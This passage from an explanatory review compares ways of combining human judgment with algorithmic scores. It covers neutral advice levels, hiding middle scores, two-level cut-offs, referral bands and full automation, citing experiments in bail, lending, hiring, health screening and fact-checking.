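In the same example, the best cut-off for advice is far from the best cut-off for a decision. With the lender's costs, a machine deciding alone should refuse every case where M is above 0.1, but one advising an undistorted officer should recommend refusal only above 0.5. Each band of advice then contributes w²/2 × ab/(a + b), so equal bands are best whatever the costs are. The advice conveys information, and the officer applies the costs afterwards. A lender that used its referral band of 0.041 to 0.259 unchanged on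 an advice screen would probably have the wrong cut-offs.

### The guarantee, and what it depends on

McLaughlin and Spiess prove a more general result that doesn't require uniform or independent signals. If a neutral level is available, some advice rule does at least as well as either the person or the machine alone.

The proof compares two rules. The first gives the neutral message every time, so the person decides as they would without a machine. The second never uses the neutral message and recommends what the machine would have done alone. Someone who fears blame overrules "refuse" only when their estimate of the risk is below a / (a + b + y). This is lower than the correct threshold, so overruling never increases the expected loss. The same holds for "pass" advice. The second rule therefore does at least as well as the machine alone, and the better of the two rules does at least as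 well as either the person or the machine alone.

This guarantee is modest. It establishes that a good enough rule exists but not how to find it, and the gain over the better of person and machine may be zero. It also requires the neutral message to carry no extra blame, which an institution can't assume. If an officer passes a "neutral" applicant who then defaults, a manager may ask why the officer passed someone the machine wouldn't recommend. In the uniform example, suppose a false pass after a neutral message adds the same 2 to the person's loss as one after "refuse". The best three-level loss rises from 0.089 to 0.096, and the gain from the third level falls to 0.043, almost what it would be with no blame. The third message still informs the person but gives them hardly any extra freedom.

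### Hiding the score in the middle

Many systems show the person the score itself. This should be better than any number of levels, but people may treat a high score as advice to refuse. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore consider a machine that shows high and low scores but withholds those in the middle.

The second example has the same two signals, but now the probability of a bad case is (H + M)/2, so even someone with both signals makes mistakes. The machine's score ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. Suppose again that either mistake carries a loss of 1, and that the person loses 2 more for a false pass if the score was above 0.5. The person's threshold for refusing those cases is then 1/4. Every one of them has a higher probability of being bad than that, so the person refuses them all, whatever their own signal. If the person doesn't see the score, they assume the average of 0.5, feel no pressure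 either way and go by their own signal.

Based on the model's expected losses, the best range to hide for the person who fears blame, among ranges centred on 0.5, is about 0.40 to 0.60.

| Scores the person sees | Loss without extra blame | Loss with extra blame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| All | 0.333 | 0.354 |
| All except 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.336 | 0.340 |

Withholding the middle scores removes about two-thirds of the damage caused by blame. But it does harm when the person is fully rational, because they would have used a score of 0.42 differently from one of 0.58. It takes information away from the person, unlike adding a neutral level to two-level advice, which gives them more. Withholding scores is worthwhile only if the distortion from blame is real, so an institution should have some evidence of it before hiding anything from its staff.

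The hidden range also has to include scores on both sides of the threshold. If the machine hid only scores between 0.5 and 0.6, the person would work out that a missing score meant a fairly risky case, and hiding the score would act as "refuse" advice.

### Bail advice in Kentucky

A change in Kentucky's bail law made it possible to separate the effect of advice from the effect of the score behind it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. A checklist gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points for the risk of missing court or being rearrested. Judges heard only the risk level, which was low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more.

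In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. Officials calculated the risk levels the same way as before. If advice matters only because it informs judges about risk, judges who already knew the levels had no reason to change their decisions. If it shifts blame away from judges, they should have become more lenient with low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

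Judges became more lenient. Compared with the high-risk group, release without money bail rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Part of this rise may have come from the law also requiring judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the advice itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants near the cut-off. Albright also found that lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, even though judges almost certainly already knew they were low risk.

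Albright's explanation, given in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article on the study, is that some of the blame for a lenient choice may now fall on the legislature. This differs slightly from the model because it reduces the weight of mistakes that follow the advice, rather than increasing the weight of mistakes that go against it. The effect on decisions can be identical. If "pass" advice halves the officer's share of the blame for a default, the officer's threshold is 1 / (1 + 4.5) = 0.18, the same as when the advice doubles the weight the officer gives to a false refusal.

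Other explanations are possible. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they saw it as an instruction from the legislature, or because they had to give a reason for overruling it, though a few words such as "flight risk" would do. Both would change decisions without changing the judge's view of the risk, so the model's main point still holds. The Kentucky data also offer some support for the assumption about neutral advice. McKay reports that decisions did not change for high-risk defendants just above the cut-off, who got no recommendation, so judges don't seem to have taken the lack of one as advice to be harsh.

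The cut-off was a policy choice. About 90% of cases had a low or moderate score, but judges had been releasing people without money bail in only 32%. A cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched their existing practice. McLaughlin and Spiess note that recommendation dependence can improve decisions when the person's own costs differ from the institution's. If judges were too cautious because only their lenient mistakes were visible, advice that distorted their decisions towards leniency may have corrected for that caution.

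Advice doesn't always have such large effects. In the Dane County trial, it had little overall effect on the judge. A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms based on risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. Albright measured judges' first bail decisions, which can change a good deal without much change in the jail population. The variation between judges makes the cut-offs harder to set, because the best ones depend on x and y, which may differ between courtrooms.

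### Designing advice around the response

The guarantee also assumes that people overrule the machine only with good reason. But in another study of bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. Judges like these would make better decisions if the advice influenced them more.

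McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, drop the assumption that people respond rationally. They describe each person's response by what the person would decide after a neutral message and whether they would comply with a recommendation. They assume only that advice never pushes anyone in the opposite direction. Advice to refuse an applicant then changes the decision only if the officer would otherwise have passed the applicant and would comply. The average risk of everyone with the same score is the wrong figure to use, because it includes applicants the officer would have refused anyway and others the officer will pass regardless.

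They tested this with 1,083 people recruited online, who each made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. The participants saw which job each applicant wanted. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. The machine used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Someone who used either piece of information alone perfectly would have been right 76% of the time. Participants earned a bonus if one randomly chosen decision was correct.

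| Advice | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | None | None | None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Triage | Don't hire | Neutral | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire | 81.6% |
| Complementary Triage | Don't hire | Neutral | Hire | Don't hire | 80.1% |

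"Predictive" advice is the decision the machine would make on its own, and people who received it did no better than the machine. "Complementary" advice differs only for type E. Most type E applicants are good, largely because of the engineers among them. Participants could see for themselves that engineers were worth hiring, and "don't hire" is better advice for the other type E applicants. Changing the advice for type E raised accuracy by more than five percentage points.

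Adding a neutral level raised accuracy by 2.6 points for the "Predictive" advice and lowered it by 1.5 points for the "Complementary" advice, though the second difference is too small to distinguish from chance. A perfectly rational participant would have done best with "Complementary Triage", making one mistake in 25. Real participants did worse when the machine left the decision to them, partly because they tended to hire from each group in proportion to how many of its members were good, rather than always hiring from the better groups. The value of a neutral level therefore depends on how good people's own judgment is.

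Complexity may also have contributed. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 wrongly answered at least one question about how their system worked, and the differences between the systems were clearer among the rest. Nobody faced blame for going against the advice, so the experiment provides little evidence about the benefit that the first paper emphasises. Researchers have also tested three-signal advice in fact-checking and two-level advice with loan officers.

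An institution rarely knows as much about its staff as these experimenters did. For that situation McLaughlin and Spiess propose learning from mistakes, using records of decisions that people made without advice. For each type of applicant, the lender would look separately at those its officers passed and those they refused:

- If more than 10% of the applicants they passed defaulted, the machine advises "refuse".
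- If fewer than 10% of the applicants they refused would have defaulted, it advises "pass".
- If neither holds, it gives the neutral message.

If both conditions hold, the machine gives whichever advice should bring the larger improvement. This rule has the best worst-case result if people are at least as likely to comply when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right, and if their decisions without a recommendation don't get worse. If officers are more likely to comply when they would have been wrong, the machine can advise more often. If they are twice as likely to comply then as when they would have been right, the 10% limit for "refuse" advice falls to about 5%. A lender applying this rule has the usual difficulty that it doesn't know how many refused applicants would have defaulted.

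The other option is to try several kinds of advice at random and keep, for each type of applicant, the recommendation that led to the most correct decisions. In the hiring experiment, this method selects the "Triage" advice, although people with the "Complementary" advice did better overall. The method assumes, it seems wrongly here, that the response to a message doesn't depend on what the machine recommends for other types. Participants saw the word "hire" but not the applicant's personality type, so when the machine stopped recommending type E, "hire" became more reliable for all the other types. A lender should therefore test whole systems of advice against each other instead of assembling one from the best parts.

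### Counting the same evidence twice

A person with no fear of blame can still give too much weight to advice that rests on evidence they have already considered. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows with an example how large this mistake can be. A disease affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the machine each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one positive flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%. After two independent flags, it is 83.1%.

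But if the machine has read the same X-ray as the doctor and only repeats what the doctor saw, the second flag adds nothing and the probability is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the flags as independent will believe it is 83.1%. This error, called correlation neglect, distorts the person's estimate of the risk, whereas recommendation dependence distorts what they do with the estimate.

In the model that Amin and colleagues analyse, a person estimates a number from their own information and the machine's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the machine's information that the person already has. Precision measures how much each source reveals, and the loss is the average squared error. If the starting information has precision t, the person's has precision h and the machine's has precision s, then a person who ignores the overlap has an expected loss of

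1/T + 2λs/T², where T = t + h + s.

The person alone has a loss of 1/(t + h) and the machine alone 1/(t + s). When λ is below one half, advice always helps. When λ is above one half, advice helps only if s exceeds (t + h)(2λ − 1), so a weak machine makes the person's decisions worse. The following figures use t = h = 1 and an overlap of two-thirds.

| Machine's precision, s | Person alone | Person with advice | Machine alone |
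|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.750 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.465 | 0.444 |

With these values, advice is the best arrangement only while the machine's precision is between about 0.67 and 1.11. If the overlap is more than 0.75, advice is never best, and the institution should switch directly from the person to the machine once the machine is more precise than the person.

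This is a problem for the third view. In the model, if people keep ignoring the overlap as machines improve, the machine always ends up doing better alone. A person who allowed for the overlap correctly would always add something from their own information. But the model concerns numerical estimates, and real officers may learn over time which parts of a score repeat what is in the file.

A neutral level reduces double counting only in the cases where it appears. Amin and colleagues suggest training the machine to predict what people miss, and designing the screen to separate new information from what the person already knows. A loan officer who has read an applicant's income would then see how the applicant's risk compares with that of others with the same income, and could add that to their own judgment without counting the income twice.

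## Fourth view: two levels are enough

The fourth view drops the middle level and comes in two forms. The machine should advise only "pass" or "refuse" if a person has to make every decision, and it should decide every case alone if nothing requires a person. Supporters of both forms doubt that people have enough knowledge that the machine lacks to make a middle level worthwhile.

### How hiding the score can help

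*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) argues for two-level advice. "Coarsening" means replacing an exact score with a few broad bands. An officer who weighed the score correctly would do best with the exact figure, but the paper is about officers who give it too much or too little weight.

Suppose both mistakes are equally bad, so the right threshold is 0.5, and the model has already used everything in the file. The officer should follow the score, but instead averages it with their own estimate. For an applicant whom the officer puts at 0.7 and the machine at 0.4, the average is 0.55, and the officer wrongly refuses. The officer would make the same mistake with this applicant at any score between 0.3 and 0.5.

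Now suppose the officer learns only that the score is below 0.5, and that such scores average 0.2. The officer averages 0.7 and 0.2, gets 0.45 and passes the applicant. The message groups scores between 0.3 and 0.5, which the officer would have got wrong if shown the exact score, with lower scores, for which the officer would have passed the applicant anyway.

Pooling can also make decisions worse. If the officer rates an applicant at 0.9, they would pass the applicant after seeing an exact score of 0.05. With only the message "below 0.5", the average is 0.55 and they refuse. Whether two levels work better than the exact score therefore depends on how often each situation arises.

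In the same example, a neutral level can make decisions worse. Suppose the machine gives a neutral message for scores between 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.5. The officer who starts at 0.7 now moves to 0.6 and refuses everyone in that band, including the applicants between 0.4 and 0.5 whom the two-level message would have led them to pass. A neutral level gives more weight to the officer's own judgment, which is a mistake if that judgment adds nothing. But it also makes "pass" advice stronger, because that advice now covers only scores below 0.4, and this can persuade some officers who would have ignored the weaker version.

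### Where to put the single cut-off

If the designer knew the officer's own estimate for each file, an officer who misweighs the exact score would always do better with a cut-off tailored to that file than with the score. Designers rarely know this estimate, so Dreyfuss and Hoong look for one cut-off for all files. Moving this cut-off changes which cases get which message and how willing people are to follow each message.

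They prove that the best cut-off is close to the threshold the machine would use if it decided alone, provided two main conditions hold. A small change in the cut-off must have little effect on who follows the advice, and the cases where people follow it must resemble cases in general. The second condition holds whenever people have no private information.

Both conditions fail in McLaughlin and Spiess's example with two independent signals. With the lender's costs, the machine's own threshold is 0.1, but the best cut-off for two-level advice is 0.5. If the advice changed at 0.1 instead, an undistorted officer would follow it whenever their own signal was between 0.09 and 0.91. Of the cases the machine scores at 0.1, 10% are bad overall, but only about 1.2% are bad among those where the officer follows the advice. The officer can already identify most of the other bad cases from their own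 signal. "Refuse" would therefore be poor advice in the cases where the officer follows it.

### The loan experiment

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested their approach on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged 50 real applications to Home Credit, an international lender, in five sets of ten with different kinds of advice. They saw the applicant's income, employment, loan size and credit scores. The machine had this information and more, and the specialists' judgments did not help to predict repayment once the machine's score was known. Every correct decision earned ten cents, so wrongly approving a loan cost a specialist the same as wrongly refusing one.

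The machine's score was the chance of repayment. In three of the sets, specialists learned only whether the score was above a cut-off.

| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Exact score | 70% |
| Above or below 30 | 69% |
| Above or below 50 | 74% |
| Above or below 70 | 67% |

The cut-off at 50, which the theory recommends, was 6 percentage points better than no advice and 4 points better than the exact score. The lead over the exact score was 2.9 points after allowing for differences in the applications. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with this cut-off than with the exact score, saving roughly three seconds a file. The other two cut-offs did no better than the exact score, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the gain.

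The specialists' decisions fit the proposed mechanism. When they saw the exact score, they gave too much weight to their own view of the file. With the cut-off at 50, they mostly followed the message if their own estimate of the chance of repayment was between about 40% and 90%.

This is good evidence that a well-placed cut-off can beat an exact score, but we can learn little from it about a middle level because no set had three-level advice. Most of the gain came from fewer false refusals, which are the cheaper mistake for a lender with a = 1 and b = 9. That lender's threshold would correspond to a repayment score of 90, far above any cut-off in the experiment.

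The result may also depend on the task and the people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found no benefit from coarsening in a fact-checking experiment. Among the loan specialists, the cut-off at 50 raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points compared with no advice, but women's by only 2.6. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that choosing a cut-off for each specialist would add another 2.5 points on average, and they have registered a second experiment to test this.

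The machine alone would have been right 82% of the time, 8 percentage points more than specialists with the best advice. Dreyfuss and Hoong set full automation aside because legal liability and fair-lending rules often keep a person in charge of consumer loans. Where those constraints don't apply, their results support full automation more strongly than two-level advice.

### A reviewer who looks skilled but adds nothing

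Full automation is easy to justify when the reviewer has no useful private information. The machine can already make the best decision the available information allows, so a review can only add errors and cost.

Such a reviewer can be hard to recognise. Suppose 900 of the lender's applicants score 0.02 and 100 score 0.6. The officer notices the same warning signs as the machine, so refuses 5% of the first group and 90% of the second. But within each group, the officer is no more likely to refuse a bad applicant than a good one.

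| Risk score | Applicants | Good applicants refused | Bad applicants passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 900 | 44 of 882 | 17 of 18 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 36 of 40 | 6 of 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 80 of 922 | 23 of 78 |

A machine that passed the first group and refused the second would lose $202,000, compared with $288,000 for the officer, before counting the officer's time. The officer loses more despite appearing skilled overall, turning down about 9% of good applicants and 70% of bad ones.

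The officer's averages would also mislead a lender that used them to set a middle band. According to the formula, a review at a score of 0.1 would be worth up to about $555, but the review is worth nothing if the officer can't tell good applicants from bad ones with the same score.

### What the combined evidence covers

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

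The result depended heavily on whether the AI or the person was better alone. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI when the AI was better, but when the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46. One set of experiments used the same design for two tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right about 55% of the time and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone reached 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

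The average loss may not be stable over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. However, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a later analysis of generative AI by the 2024 team, used AI agents to find and read the studies and again found a loss. Among 171 results that included how the AI performed alone, the combination was worse than the better of the two by 0.35. Leaving out outlying experiments reduced the gap to 0.20. The analysis excluded simple predictive models, so it may not apply to ordinary credit scoring.

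These findings are a problem for the third view, but they are much weaker evidence about referral. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other differences between the experiments could explain this.

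Averages over a whole task can also hide a useful middle band. Suppose the lender's machine gets 16 of its 800 most confident decisions wrong and 54 of the other 200. An officer who decides every case with the machine's advice gets 60 of the first group wrong and 30 of the second.

| Arrangement | Errors in the 800 | Errors in the 200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| Officer with advice on every case | 60 | 30 | 90 |
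| Machine decides 800, officer decides 200 | 16 | 30 | 46 |

A study that compared only the first two arrangements would show that the officer makes things worse overall, but not that referral would still remove a third of the machine's errors.

### Replacing some of the doctors

An institution can also keep its best decision-makers and replace the others with an algorithm. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, tested this on records from free health checks for Chinese couples planning a pregnancy. The records included doctors' judgments of whether each couple was at high risk of an abnormal birth, as well as the outcome. The analysis covered 584 doctors with more than 300 cases each.

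They compared the share of abnormal births each doctor had flagged, and each doctor's rate of false alarms, with what the machine could achieve. They replaced a doctor only if they were at least 95% confident that the machine could do better on both measures. 269 of the 584 doctors met this condition. On a separate set of cases, the combined system flagged 33.2% of abnormal births, up from 22.6% for the doctors alone. False alarms fell from 20.7% to 18.6% of normal births.

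Feng and colleagues then reversed the burden of proof, keeping a doctor only if there was equally strong evidence that the doctor was better. Just six or seven stayed, depending on the test. For about 300 doctors, the evidence was therefore too weak to justify either choice, and whether they kept their role depended on the default. Replacing more than half of the doctors brought little further benefit.

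They also tried replacing individual decisions where a doctor seemed likely to be wrong, which is close to the second view. This wasn't clearly better than replacing all of a doctor's decisions. The study is some evidence that sorting cases isn't always worth the trouble, though it didn't test a middle band based on the machine's uncertainty.

One weakness is that a correct warning can look like a false alarm. If a couple acted on a doctor's warning and then had a normal birth, the records would count against the doctor. The result also depends on the doctors knowing little beyond the records. In a simulation where 750 of 2,000 doctors made good use of private information, combining the retained doctors with the machine beat the machine alone.

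### Lenders that kept their officers

Evidence from lending is closer to the original problem. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company let its AI decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought back loan officers because, under a new cap on interest rates, the AI was rejecting too many applicants. The officers saw the AI's recommendation, met the applicant for about half an hour and made the final decision.

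For loans approved in 2024, the officers' changes lowered profit by an average of about 0.5% of the amount lent, although they raised it in 52% of cases. Officers did better when they used information such as an applicant's family support or the reasons for a lawsuit. They did worse when they were tired, dealt with complex applications or had personal connections to the borrower. The sample left out applicants whom the officers refused, so these results don't include the money they saved by turning down bad loans.

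Other results favour keeping people involved. The World Economic Forum (2014) describes a lender whose average loan officer added annual profit worth three times their pay, compared with an algorithm that used only hard data. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers decided more accurately when encouraged to question the AI than when they accepted its recommendations automatically. These findings make it hard to defend full automation as a general rule for lending, even though the officers in China added nothing on average.

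### When this view wins

Full automation is better when there is no recognisable group of applicants for whom review saves more than it costs. For the lender with a = 1, b = 9 and reviews at $200, review saves the most at a score of 0.1. Even there, an officer is worth consulting only if they refuse bad applicants at a rate at least 22 percentage points higher than good ones. A stronger model also tends to leave fewer applicants near the threshold, which reduces how much review can save.

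The lender can check this without knowing what would have happened to refused applicants. Suppose it sends applicants with a calibrated score of 0.1 to the officer and tracks the 500 the officer approves. If the officer's review adds no information beyond the score, about 50 of them will default. If the officer turns down 10% of good applicants and approves 20% of bad ones, about 12 will default.

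If a person must decide every case, a high default rate among those 500 is also a reason to give two-level advice rather than a neutral message.

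## Does referral raise accuracy? A two-stage fact-checking experiment

Most experiments on people and machines leave referral out. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compares referral with advice on the same online fact-checking task and calculates how the machine would have done alone. An August 2026 revision estimates what happens when a much stronger machine takes over.

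### How often people are right when they know the score

The machine gives each statement a calibrated probability, x, of being true. If it labels the statement itself, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), which is 0.8 when x is 0.8 or 0.2. Agarwal and colleagues write V(x) for the probability that a person labels the statement correctly after learning x. The best rule is then simple:

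- If V(x) is above max(x, 1 − x), refer the statement to a person.
- Otherwise the machine labels it, as true if x is above 0.5 and as false if x is below.

In lending terms, a true statement is a good case and labelling it true means passing it, so the risk score p is 1 − x. As in learning to defer, the rule compares the person with the machine, but using only the score.

V(x) accounts for how people respond to the score. They may ignore it, misread it or stop making an effort because of it, and all of these responses affect how often they are right. An institution can therefore estimate V(x) from ordinary records of decisions people made when shown the score.

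This model would never bypass a perfectly rational person, because such a person could always copy the machine, so V(x) would be at least max(x, 1 − x). The loan officer in the earlier example differed because the officer's error rates didn't depend on the score. Here, the only reason to automate is that people use the score badly. The model also ignores the cost of reviews. Including it would narrow the band and mean automating the easy cases even if the reviewer were rational.

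The shape of V(x) also determines how much to tell the person. If V is convex (bowl-shaped), the person should see the exact score, because the average of V at two scores is at least as high as V at the average score. For example, the participants were right about 73% of the time at x = 0.24 and 79% at x = 0.81, an average of 76%. If they had learned only that such statements were true about half the time, they would have been right about 62% of the time.

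These calculations rest on the single assumption that only the average probability behind a message matters. People must do equally well whether "0.7" describes statements that all have a probability of 0.7 or an even mixture of statements at 0.5 and 0.9. If that holds, a single experiment is enough to predict how people will do under untried arrangements.

### Stage 1: where people beat the machine

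The statements came from FEVEROUS, a public collection. Annotators wrote them from Wikipedia text and tables, and other annotators labelled them. Agarwal and colleagues removed unsuitable statements, leaving 41,969, of which 65.4% were true. The machine was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers took the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false" as its next word and recalibrated them against the labels.

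In July 2024, 1,501 American adults recruited online each judged 30 statements. For each statement, they saw the machine's probability and a link to a Google search, then gave their own probability on a slider. They earned 35 cents for each correct label, and a lottery rewarded accurate probabilities. The screen then showed the right answer, so participants got more feedback than most loan officers do.

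Participants were right 73.5% of the time and the machine 73.3%. This near-tie hides large differences between scores.

| Machine's probability of "true", x | Machine right | Person right, V(x) | Person's advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | −3 |
| 0.33 | 67% | 67% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | 12 |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | 7 |
| 0.69 | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | −2 |

People beat the machine only for scores between 0.33 and 0.69. Their advantage is greatest at 0.5, so if a review counts as more than about 0.12 of a mistake, no statement is worth referring. V was close to convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity, so the people reviewing referred statements should see the exact score.

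The band sits near the middle because both kinds of mistake count the same here, so it shouldn't be applied to the lender, where a = 1 and b = 9. Of 100 statements at x = 0.5, people get 38 wrong. If half of those mistakes are false passes, they cost 19 × 9 + 19 × 1 = 190, while refusing all 100 costs 50. The 190 may be too high, since participants would presumably label fewer statements true if they knew how much false passes cost. The lender would still have to measure V again, in money and with its own officers.

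### Stage 2: five arrangements side by side

Before the second stage of the experiment in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) registered the five arrangements they would test and the cut-offs for each. In September 2024, two thousand new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each arrangement, in random order.

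| Arrangement | Predicted from stage 1 | Result in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides confident cases, person decides the rest and sees the score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Machine decides confident cases, person decides the rest without the score | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Machine decides everything | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Person decides everything and sees one of three signals ("stoplight") | 73.2% | 72.5% |
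| Person decides everything and sees the exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Person decides everything without the machine | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Participants judged only the referred statements in the first two arrangements. For the other statements, and for all statements under full automation, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the machine's accuracy from its calibrated scores.

Referral with the score shown was 1.6 points more accurate than full automation, and 2.6 points more accurate than having a person judge every statement with the machine's exact score shown. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. This is direct evidence for a middle band. It also counts against the third view, because people who saw the exact score on every statement were slightly less accurate than the machine alone.

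But the gain is small for the work it took. Under the best arrangement, people spent an average of about 20 seconds per statement, counting those the machine decided. For 1,000 statements, that is about five and a half hours of work to prevent 16 mistakes, or 21 minutes for each. When people decided every statement with the exact score, they took more than 12 hours and made about 10 more mistakes than the machine would have made alone. An institution that already employs people to check every statement would gain a lot from a middle band, but one that had automated everything would benefit only if preventing a mistake were worth more than 21 minutes of a reviewer's time.

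### Referral without the score

Showing the score to the people who got the referred statements added only 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The score could not help them much because V is nearly flat inside the band, where people were right 62% to 69% of the time whichever score they saw.

Without the score, participants learned only that 57% of the statements they received were true. The best band for this arrangement was narrower, from about 0.40 to 0.67. Near the edges of the wider band, people need the score to do as well as the machine, so without it those statements should stay with the machine. Reviewers' time fell by a fifth, to about 16 seconds for each statement in the whole set. This arrangement is easier to set up and may be better for an institution that pays for reviews.

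Knowing that 57% were true still matters, because people judge cases differently when they know what kind they are getting. For the groups of statements that averaged 24% and 81% true, records of unaided decisions would have predicted 61% and 74% accuracy. People who knew those averages were right 73% and 78% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues also worked out a one-sided rule under which the machine labels statements above 0.58 true and refers the rest. Unaided records predict 61.2% accuracy on the referred statements, while V predicts 65.3%. A lender that trained its referral rule on old decisions could likewise underestimate how accurate officers are when they know that most of their files are risky.

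### What the three signals achieved

In the stoplight arrangement, participants judged every statement but saw only one of three scores for each. The machine showed 24% for anything below 0.40, 57% for anything from 0.40 to 0.68, and 81% for anything higher. Participants saw only the number, without colours or words such as "uncertain".

Accuracy was 72.5% with the stoplight and 72.3% with the exact score, so reducing the score to three levels did not lower accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted this because three straight lines fit V well. On each participant's first eight statements, where having seen other arrangements could not affect the results, accuracy was 74.3% with the stoplight and 72.1% with the exact score, but that difference could be due to chance.

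No group of participants received two signals, so the experiment doesn't test three-level advice against two-level advice. Agarwal and colleagues plot a prediction for two signals in an appendix but don't give the number. Their other numbers allow a rough estimate. They imply that about an eighth of the statements fell in the bottom group and a third in the middle one. If the machine merged these two groups, it would show a score of about 48% for both. People are right about 62% of the time at that score, so accuracy over all statements would be about 71%. Merging the middle and top groups instead gives about the same accuracy. The best two-signal cut-off must do at least this well, so the third signal adds at most about two percentage points.

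This gain comes from information alone. The statements concerned politically neutral facts, and nobody faced blame for going against the machine, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a neutral message frees people from pressure. The middle signal also leaned towards "true", unlike McLaughlin and Spiess's neutral level.

The result seems to conflict with Dreyfuss and Hoong's finding that loan specialists did better with two levels than with the exact score. But the specialists' own judgment added nothing to the machine's, so the best they could do was follow it. When Agarwal and colleagues recalculated their optimum for an institution that only wants people to agree with the machine, they also got two levels, with a cut-off between 0.52 and 0.53. Which format is better may therefore depend mostly on whether the reviewer knows anything the machine doesn't.

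### Why people overrule a confident machine

Moehring told Krass (*Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, 2025) that participants sometimes overrode the machine even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. Participants may have overrated their own information or underrated the machine's. V can't separate these causes, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the probabilities people gave with and without the machine's score. They had not preregistered this comparison.

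Overconfidence was the main cause. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false and 16% of those they called certainly true. In a simple model of how they combined their own evidence with the machine's, they gave their own 1.6 times its proper weight and the machine's 0.8 times, measured in log-odds. When something they found should have doubled the odds, they treated it as if it had tripled them.

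Suppose the machine gives a statement a 0.8 probability of being true, or odds of 4 to 1, and a participant then finds independent evidence that should divide the odds by 3. The correct odds are then 4 to 3, so "true" is still the better answer. With the participant's weights, the machine's odds shrink to about 3 to 1 and the new evidence divides them by nearly 6, so the participant ends up at about 1 to 2 and answers "false".

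When people saw the exact score on every statement, correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, and correcting their neglect of the machine by only 0.1. By contrast, radiologists in an earlier study by some of the same researchers gave the machine about a quarter of its proper weight but were not overconfident about their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. If so, an institution shouldn't base its band on a study of lay participants, since its staff may overrule the machine in different cases.

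People also spent less time on a statement when the machine's score was near certainty, about 40% less at x = 1 than at x = 0.5. This did little harm overall, because seeing the score lowered the share of statements that people could have judged correctly from their own evidence by only about 0.1 points. The drop was 2.7 points for statements scored below 0.25, but the machine should decide those anyway.

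An institution might try to overcome people's resistance by exaggerating the scores, for instance by showing 100% whenever the machine's true estimate is above 75%. If people took the exaggerated scores at face value, predicted accuracy would be 74.7%. Once they learned to recognize the exaggeration, it would drop to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest scores.

A formula could instead combine people's own estimates with the machine's. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best such formula would be right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than the 74.9% from referral. People would have to judge every statement, which takes more than twice as long.

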